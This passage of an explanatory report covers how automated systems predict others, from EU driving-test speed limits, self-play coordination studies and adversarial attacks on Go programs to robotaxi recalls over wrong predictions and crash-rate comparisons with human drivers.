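Fixed limits are easy to test, but they can fail to match how people move. While the EU regulation was still a draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and two federations representing cyclists and pedestrians objected to its speeds of 5 km/h for pedestrians and 15 km/h for cyclists. ETSC's *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities* points out that these are commonly quoted averages. A limit set at the average leaves out roughly half of the people it should protect. Even as averages, the figures are low for some places. Dutch cyclists average 17.3 km/h in urban areas, and riders of ordinary electric bicycles average 20.1 km/h. The letter proposed using the speed that 95% of pedestrians stay below, and at least as strict a standard for cyclists. The Commission kept both limits.

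Elaine Herzberg's crossing would have been just outside the limits of the regulation's test, since she was crossing the lane at an estimated 5.5 km/h and the Uber car was travelling at about 70 km/h. The test's guarantees therefore may not cover a pedestrian crossing an ordinary road at a normal walking pace.

The regulation's general requirement to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions still applies to cyclists who ride faster than the limit. If someone crosses faster than the limit and the ADS can no longer avoid them, it may switch to reducing the harm only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. A cyclist at 20 km/h is foreseeable in any European city, but a manufacturer that designs only to pass the test has little reason to go beyond the limits.

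A single limit also suits some road users better than others. One proposal for the UN guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have safety cases cover children and animals as well, because they can't be expected to respond predictably to signals or traffic rules.

### Cars that get in the way

Widening the limits brings back the freezing robot problem. With no limit on how hard the car in front can brake, the RSS formula treats it as already stationary. The table extends the example at 20 m/s, with every car 5 metres long and keeping exactly the minimum distance.

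| Assumed maximum braking of the car ahead | Minimum distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 s | 1,350 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 2.8 s | 1,170 |
| No limit | 81.5 m | 4.1 s | 830 |

Raising the limit from 6 to 8 m/s² reduces the lane's capacity by about 14%, which may be acceptable to avoid a crash. Removing the limit reduces capacity by nearly 40%. Other drivers would also cut into an 81-metre gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

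Changing lanes is harder still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that waits for a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust, and reject this as too cautious for most societies. Regulators seem to agree. The EU requires an automated driving system (ADS) to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic, and a British proposal for the UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), states that others may have to adjust their speed when an ADS joins from a ramp or waits at a turn.

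The conflict almost disappears at low speed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) set rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. These cars must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path, without the limits that apply on the road. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 km/h stops within about 6 metres once its brakes are fully applied, so it can assume much less about other people.

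On faster roads, part of the trouble comes from RSS's assumption that a driver either does nothing or brakes hard. Good drivers ease off early when something looks wrong. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), a study from the EU's Joint Research Centre, compared RSS with two driver models from an earlier UN regulation for motorway driving and with a new model that brakes gently in anticipation. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations in which a crash was unavoidable, and the new model also fitted real traffic data best. A car that drives this way can keep a moderate distance most of the time and increase it when the driver ahead seems likely to brake, but it must again predict what that driver will do.

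## Game-playing agents trained to expect copies of themselves, from 2019

A program can also learn what to expect of others by playing with them, and the easiest partner to provide is a copy of itself. In self-play, an agent controls every player in a game and gradually improves at playing each one. This method produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go.

During training, the value of each move depends on how the agent's copy responds, so the agent learns to favor moves that work well with the copy, even if no other partner would respond the same way. The agent may not explicitly predict what its partner will do, but its choices work well only if the partner behaves like the agent.

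Wrongly expecting perfect play rarely hurts an agent in competition, but it can in cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent assumes its opponent will play perfectly and picks a move worth 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the move that earns the team 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly. If the partner makes a mistake, the team gets 1, the worst result in the game.

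### The lever game

Coordination can fail even when a cooperative partner makes no mistake. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. They score only if both pull the same lever, earning 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, because its copy always pulls the same lever. Two agents trained separately may settle on different levers. On average, such pairs match one time in nine and earn about 0.11. Researchers use the term cross-play for tests that pair agents from separate training runs. Both agents could have earned 0.9 by pulling the lever that pays less, because it is the only one that strangers can tell apart from the rest. If it also paid 1, two strangers could average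 no more than 0.1.

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, finds the 0.9 lever by shuffling the copy's labels during training:

choose π to maximize the average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and J is the expected score of a pair of policies. Each φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Swapping two levers that both pay 1 changes nothing, so the copy of an agent that favours lever 3 may pull any of the nine. No φ can move the 0.9 lever, because its payoff is different. If the agent pulls that lever with probability q, its average score is

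0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This is 0.11 when q is 0, about 0.25 when q is 0.5, and 0.9 when q is 1. Hu and colleagues' agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever, and also pulled it when paired with separately trained partners.

Other-play works best if the partner's designers also use it. Hu and colleagues argue that it is then the best choice for everyone, although *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal. People may coordinate differently. For example, two strangers facing a row of real levers might both pull the leftmost one. Other-play is designed to ignore such cues, so it seems better suited to pairing programs from different companies than to pairing a program with a person.

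### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and a perfect score is 25. For each training method, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents that differed in network design or random starting point. One method, other-play, shuffled the colours of the cards. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

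| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first row shows how badly a private code can fail. One self-play agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Both agents registered the hint correctly, so this was not a perception error.

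Shuffling the colours prevents codes that depend on a particular colour, but not all codes. One agent trained with other-play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are shuffled.

Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so success with near-copies is weak evidence of success with people. The other-play agent's average was also only slightly higher than the roughly 15 points averaged by a hand-written program from 2017 that was designed to play well with people.

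### Two cooks in one kitchen

Hanabi players take turns, but in many tasks people and machines act at the same time. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to study such tasks. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In one of the five kitchens the cooks easily bump into each other, and in another neither can make a soup alone.

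The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in two and trained a network on each half to imitate human play. They then trained a new agent to play with one of these networks and used the other in place of a person in tests.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the imitation human player. Some drop was unavoidable because the imitation was a weaker cook than a copy. To find out how large that drop was, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the imitation they used for testing. The self-play agents scored far below this agent, while the agent trained with the other imitation came closer to its score.

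Next, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with a human model scored higher than both the self-play agent and an agent from a small training population. In the other two, it scored about as high as the better of those agents. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them.

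The result also depends partly on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, many because the players seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. When those games were included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the advantage over population training held.

The failures they observed were easy to recognize:

- In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It waited there for its human partner to collect the soup while the person filled the bottom pot.
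- In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected everyone to walk in one direction. It collided with people coming the other way, and kept colliding until they gave way.
- In a cramped kitchen, it insisted on one route to the delivery point even when a person was standing in it.

The agents received the exact state of the kitchen, so the substitution test would have nothing to correct. Carroll and colleagues also measured the wrong expectation directly by using each agent's policy to predict what people did. The imitations predicted this fairly well, but the self-play policies did poorly. However, the imitations never learned during a game, so training with one could not prepare an agent for people who adapt to it.

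### Partners with different habits and tastes

Recordings of people are expensive, so many researchers vary the simulated partners instead. In fictitious co-play, they train several self-play agents from different random starting points and save copies of each early, midway and late in training. A new agent then trains with all of these copies, which range from unskilled players to experts with different habits.

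The habits can be ones that people have. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners chosen to follow different conventions, then tested it and three other agents in a study with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent with which people scored higher than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner.

Training partners who differ in skill and habits may still all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who prefers tomatoes and starts a tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. Its training partners had all pursued the highest score, which in that kitchen meant making onion soup, so it had never trained with a partner that had another goal. The remedy is to include partners with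 their own preferences, even ones that lower the score.

Another repair keeps the agent's own play close to people's. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) cites two examples, by Jacob and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, which build a preference for human-like moves into the agent's search. A standard form of the idea is

π(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where h(a) is how often people choose action a, Q(a) is the score the agent expects from it, and λ sets how much human habit counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secret signal in Hanabi leads to 24 points with a copy and an ordinary hint to 22, but people choose the ordinary hint 500 times as often. At λ = 1, the agent prefers the ordinary hint by 68 to 1. At λ = 0.1, it almost always gives the secret signal. The designers have to choose λ, and they also need enough human data to estimate h.

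### Unfamiliar people in unfamiliar kitchens

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to play in many kitchens, because habits that suit only one kitchen would no longer help it. In 2025, Jha and colleagues confirmed that training in varied kitchens helped self-play agents work with people, but they could not get good results when they also varied the partners.

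Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combined varied partners with varied kitchens. They first trained several self-play agents on computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with early, middle and late versions of them, again in varied kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on the partner's move, so it had to learn something about its partner.

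In the test, 73 people played with this agent and five others in two of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens. This agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had trained specifically in each. It still earned the highest scores, and people rated it the most adaptable.

The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of a partner's skill loosely matched the experience people reported. When both pots needed onions and its simulated partner was skilled, it put its own onions in the nearest pot. With a simulated beginner, it completed the other pot first so that at least one soup would cook. Its predictions were less accurate for people who scored poorly, who probably needed the most help.

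Varied kitchens probably explain much of the agent's success, though removing the prediction task also clearly lowered its scores with other agents. Variety among its training partners may not be the main reason. By Zhang and colleagues' own measure, those partners differed from one another less than the partners in the three rival populations they measured, with a score of 0.30 against 0.31 to 0.43.

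*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that training with varied, imperfect partners also helped in games with 40 people, though scores with people were generally lower than with other agents. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) studied teams of two people and one agent, where the agent also has to anticipate how the people will respond to each other.

### Did superhuman Go programs misread their opponents?

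In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, the strongest public Go program of the time. This was unexpected because Go is competitive, so an opponent's odd moves should only help a strong program. The attacker learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo stronger than any human, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million.

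*Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attacker forms a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

This looks like a theory-of-mind error. KataGo learned by playing copies of itself, and during self-play it uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves. An opponent who plays badly everywhere except around one ring plays nothing like those copies.

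But the evidence points to a misjudgement of the board. In Go, a group of stones survives as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests that the network counts liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. This works for a branching group, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way around, so the network counts the same liberties more than once. When Wu edited such positions to break the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Three other Go programs made the same mistake when he gave them test positions with no opponent involved.

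KataGo could have avoided the loss by evaluating the ring correctly, without knowing anything about its opponent, because in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a move that holds up against the best reply holds up against every reply. Its evaluation of a position is arguably a forecast about players, since it learned to predict who wins games between copies of itself. That forecast can be right for copies, because a ring in danger may survive if neither copy detects the threat, but it would be wrong for a perfect player as well as for this strange one. In the lever game, knowing more about the levers would not have helped the self-play agents, because the right lever depended on the partner.

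KataGo observed the position correctly but evaluated it wrongly, so its mistake was not a perception error either. Losing to an unusual opponent does not show that a program made wrong assumptions about how that opponent would behave.

### Three defences and new attacks

Wang and colleagues' first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early when it played without search. A simple rule stopped that attack completely, so they trained a new attacker against the protected program and found the ring attack.

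The same thing happened with the ring attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one later version, even though that version searched only 32 positions per move. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

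*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers. The defending program searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| More training from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

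The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when that defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096.

The third defence also tested part of Wu's explanation. He had linked the miscounting to KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information only between neighbouring points at each step. The third defence used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it misjudged rings too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only opponents who reason as it does may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Self-play can thus teach a cook to expect the wrong behaviour from its partner and give a Go program too little practice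 with rings.

The KataGo project has since released its own transformer network. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the network misreads complicated fights less often. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that the new design alone will not stop ring attacks.

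## Robotaxi recalls for wrong predictions, 2022 to 2026

Companies that operate robotaxis, or driverless taxis, sometimes discover on public roads that their software wrongly predicts what other road users will do. A company that decides its software has a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In at least five reports filed between 2022 and 2025, the company traced a crash or traffic violation to a wrong prediction of what another vehicle would do.

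The companies control the cars themselves, and in all five recalls they had already updated the software when they filed, so no car had to go back to a garage.

### A jointed bus and a towed pickup

Two of the forecasts were wrong about how a vehicle moves. On 23 March 2023, a San Francisco city bus with two jointed sections pulled out of a stop ahead of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi's software detected both sections, but as the bus moved into the lane, the rear section hid the front one. When the bus then slowed down, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would move with it. The robotaxi braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

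The software seems to have misjudged the speed of the bus's front section because it had a wrong idea of how a jointed vehicle moves, so motion-model error is a better description than perception error. The rear section was visibly slowing, and because the two sections are joined, the software had enough information to work out the front section's speed. The substitution test does point to a perception error, since the software would presumably have braked in time if it had received the true speed. Nothing in Cruise's account concerns the bus driver's goals or beliefs. Cruise installed new software two days later but did not explain what it had changed.

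That December in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels were turned to one side, so it rolled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi came up from behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and neither injured anyone.

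Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion but does not describe the predicted path. A towed vehicle normally follows in line behind the tow truck. If the software predicted that the pickup would do this, it would have predicted a clear lane, and the mistake was a motion-model error. But the report does not rule out a perception error, because the software could also have predicted the wrong path if it had misidentified the pickup as driving under its own power. Waymo again fixed the problem with a software update that it did not describe.

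### Drivers who did something else

Two other crashes began with a wrong prediction of what a driver would do. On 3 June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that the car would turn right, directly into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard in the middle of the turn to avoid a head-on collision. The driver instead left the turn lane, went straight and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

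Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) defends the forecast as reasonable because the car was in the right-turn lane. Lane markings are good evidence of where a driver will go if the driver obeys them, but this driver was already speeding. The software was wrong about where the driver intended to go, much as Uber's software in Tempe was when it assumed that anything in a lane intended to travel along it.

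The car's speed was also evidence against a turn. A car whose tyres can grip at 0.8 g has to stay below about 24 mph on a curve with a 15-metre radius, so a driver doing 40 mph would have had to brake sharply first. Cruise does not say how far the car was from the corner. If the car was too close to slow down in time, the predicted turn was physically impossible, and the crash also involved a motion-model error.

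Cruise stopped its cars from making such left turns until it installed new software on 6 July. It reported that the update improved predictions in similar conditions and would have led the robotaxi to choose a path that avoided the crash.

An empty robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, crashed in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane, and the Zoox software predicted that it would pull out. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, apparently to pass behind the car. But Shepardson of Reuters reported that the car's driver had stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi go by. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car.

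This was a theory-of-mind error about whether the driver intended to yield. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls it an "inaccurately confident prediction", so it was also a calibration error. As in the merging example, a manoeuvre that works only if the forecast is right can be worth choosing when the probability of that is 0.99 but not when it is 0.8.

Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph, so it first let its driverless cars return to lower-speed areas. Zoox did not explain the threshold, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at 45 mph needs 2.25 times the distance to brake that it needs at 30 mph, which leaves less room to correct a wrong forecast. By 17 April, all of Zoox's cars on public roads had new software.

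### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers generally have to stop and wait. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped next to a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children getting off.

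Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the change sometimes led a car waiting for a school bus to determine that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and to drive on to clear the path.

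The cars had evidently detected the buses, since they had slowed or stopped for them. The software seems to have made a theory-of-mind error by getting the bus drivers' goal wrong. A bus driver with the stop arm out intends to stay put and wants everyone else to do the same. However, Waymo does not report what its software predicted the buses would do, and some cars may have been making way for a different vehicle.

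Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that makes its software prioritize waiting for a school bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. The company does not mention correcting the prediction itself, but the car should now stay where it is even if the software still wrongly predicts that a bus driver wants to leave.

### One mistake in every car

The number of cars that shared a mistake rose from 80 in the 2022 recall to 3,067 in the school-bus recall.

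| Recall | Systems recalled | Days from first known event to full repair | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2022 | 80 | 33 | Theory of mind |
| Cruise, 2023 | 300 | 2 | Motion model |
| Waymo, 2024 | 444 | 32 | Motion model |
| Zoox, 2025 | 270 | 9 | Theory of mind |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,067 | 56 | Theory of mind |

When a human driver misjudges a towed pickup, the next driver may judge it better. Suppose each driver independently has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a towed pickup. Two drivers in a row would then both hit the same one once in 10,000 times. If two robotaxis share a flaw that 1 pickup in 100 triggers, each would hit as many pickups as a human driver, but both would hit the same one once in 100 times. In Phoenix, the second Waymo car ran the same software as the first and met the same pickup in much the same position, so a second collision was likely.

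A large fleet also runs into rare situations quickly. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a flaw that shows up once in two million miles about once a week, while one person would need well over a century of driving to encounter it. NHTSA used similar reasoning when it had only the one media report from Atlanta, and concluded that incidents like it had very likely happened before.

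Shared software also makes fixes faster. Two days after a single crash with a bus, Cruise changed the behaviour of 300 systems, whereas human drivers learn very little from another driver's crash.

### Updates that create new failures

Waymo's features for staying out of the way of priority vehicles predated the August 2025 release, but this problem appeared only after the company changed the predictions that those features relied on. Cruise's problem with articulated buses also began with an update, released on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash.

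Forecasts can improve on average and still produce a failure like this. For example, a company's old software might misread 10,000 out of a million encounters with other road users, but none with stopped school buses. The new version might misread only 8,000, but 200 of those might involve stopped school buses. The overall error rate would fall by a fifth, and the company's engineers would find the 200 new errors only if they scored school buses separately.

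Engineers also have to check how the car responds to each forecast. A wrong prediction that a bus driver wants to leave is dangerous only if the car tries to move out of the way.

A long safety record is only limited evidence that a robotaxi's current software is safe, because most of the record comes from older versions. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, but those miles were all driven before the software release of 20 August. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned of this problem in 2017.

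### School buses after the repair

The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving or leaving, but Waymo refused.

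By early December the district had documented 19 cases. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. In January 2026 the count reached about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), and the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened its own investigation.

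NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes one of these cases. On the morning of 12 January, a school bus in Austin had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a human remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Four other vehicles had passed the bus while the Waymo car was stopped, and another passed after it.

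This failure differs from the one Waymo had repaired. The car stopped and did not move off to make way for the bus. The assistant misjudged what was there, and the car relied on the assistant's answer, much as Uber's system had relied on an attentive operator. If most of the later incidents were like this one, the November repair may have worked while a separate weakness remained.

The incidents continued into spring, and the NTSB added one from 25 March to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo completed the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into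 Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

NHTSA can open a recall query without having found that a repair failed. It keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Neither agency had announced a cause for the later incidents by late November.

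Both agencies are also investigating a crash near a school in Santa Monica, California. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The software could not have forecast the child's path if the vehicles hid her until she ran out, but a driver can expect that some child may run out near a school. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A car braking at 6 m/s² travels nearly 5 metres before it stops from 17 mph, and less than 2 metres from 10 mph. The investigators have not yet determined whether the car should have been going more slowly.

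### Floods, roadworks and smoke

Other recalls in 2026 involved failures that did not depend on misjudging another driver. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 systems, describes an empty car that encountered floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. This was most likely a planning error, because the car had detected the hazard and the failure did not involve predicting another road user's behavior. As a temporary repair, Waymo restricted driving on faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely.

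In June, a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles and attributes the incident to software that might not detect or respond to such smoke, which is mainly a perception error.

The cause is less clear in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 systems. On a single day in May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active roadworks. Waymo says the software failed to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. As with the wrong predictions, several cars in the fleet made the same mistake.

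Waymo finished updating its driverless cars by 29 June, but they entered closed freeway lanes eleven more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, and the company was still working on a final repair at the end of November.

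In one freeway incident, police were driving slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, and a Waymo car moved onto the shoulder to overtake them. The software may have recognized the police cars but treated them as ordinary slow traffic, missing their purpose, which would be a theory-of-mind error. It may instead have failed to recognize them as police. Rivers does not report what the software predicted.

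Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer until something briefly blocked its view of them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The software then had to make an assumption about someone it could no longer detect, as Cruise's software had to do with the front half of the bus. A human driver would probably have assumed that the officer's last instruction still applied.

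### When people misjudge the robotaxi

People also make wrong predictions about automated cars. In March 2025, Zoox decided to file a recall over two crashes in spring 2024 in which motorcyclists hit its test cars from behind. In Las Vegas, a rider was speeding up, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox car braked harder than necessary for a cyclist alongside. In San Francisco four days later, a rider passing between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the car.

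Both riders were injured. They presumably expected the cars to keep moving, since nothing on the road called for hard braking. In San Francisco, the software had also wrongly predicted what the rider would do.

An unexpected stop is dangerous partly because people react to it more slowly. Suppose a motorcycle is following a car, both at 15 m/s (34 mph), and the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the motorcycle at 7 m/s². To avoid a collision, the rider needs a gap of about 12.5 metres if they are ready to brake and react within 0.7 seconds, but about 24.5 metres if they take 1.5 seconds because nothing seems wrong.

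Cruise's 2022 crash may have involved the same kind of mistake. The speeding driver had reason to expect that a car halfway through a left turn would finish it, but the robotaxi stopped in the intersection.

Zoox updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless cars that November. It told NHTSA that neither braking problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm was slight, but it eventually filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position".

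### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization that US insurers fund, compared the two in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin and found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The comparison counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

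Carrier Management (2026) gives the figures behind this result. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Across all four cities, Waymo's cars were in 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries.

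Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and also includes Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. This 82% reduction is close to the IIHS figure. Waymo also calculates 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. The IIHS comparison is more independent, but it also relies on Waymo's mileage figures.

Researchers cannot make the same comparison for most other companies because Waymo is the only large robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The researchers discarded about a quarter of the crash reports, which were duplicates, described events off public roads or did not involve real crashes.

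The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, found that automated cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Some of the people who hit them may have misjudged what the cars would do, and others may not have been looking.

Crash rates combine crashes from all causes and leave out mistakes that don't end in a collision. The incidents behind Waymo's first school-bus recall didn't affect its crash rate, because the cars hit nobody.

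### Why recalls do not show how common these errors are

The number of recalls depends on what companies and regulators decide to treat as a defect. Cruise filed its 2022 report at NHTSA's suggestion, about a single crash that police blamed mainly on the other driver. Waymo and NHTSA discussed the two collisions with the towed pickup five times before Waymo decided to file. The same driving would have led to fewer recalls if a company had argued longer or the regulator had been more lenient.

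The size of a recall also does not measure how often the fault occurs, because it is the number of systems that ran the faulty software. Waymo recalled 3,067 systems over school buses, but it linked only 12 citations to the problem, all from the seven weeks between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove on too early would be more useful, but Waymo's filing does not give the number of encounters. Citations also miss some cases, including the first event that Waymo identified.

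Cruise did provide such a count in 2022, reporting one crash of this kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. But the underlying rate can't be estimated precisely from a single crash, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one crash in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million.

Most wrong predictions probably never lead to a recall. If a robotaxi predicts that a driver will yield, but brakes in time when the driver doesn't, there is no crash to report. A company could find such cases by comparing its cars' recorded predictions with what other road users did, but none of the five filings includes that comparison.

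## Whether language models can predict what others will do, from 2023

Robotaxi companies rarely publish what their software expected another driver to do, but researchers can ask a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text, what it expects someone to do. They began doing so on a large scale in 2023, using a test that psychologists had designed for young children.

### The false-belief test

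Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back to get her marble. Where will she look first?

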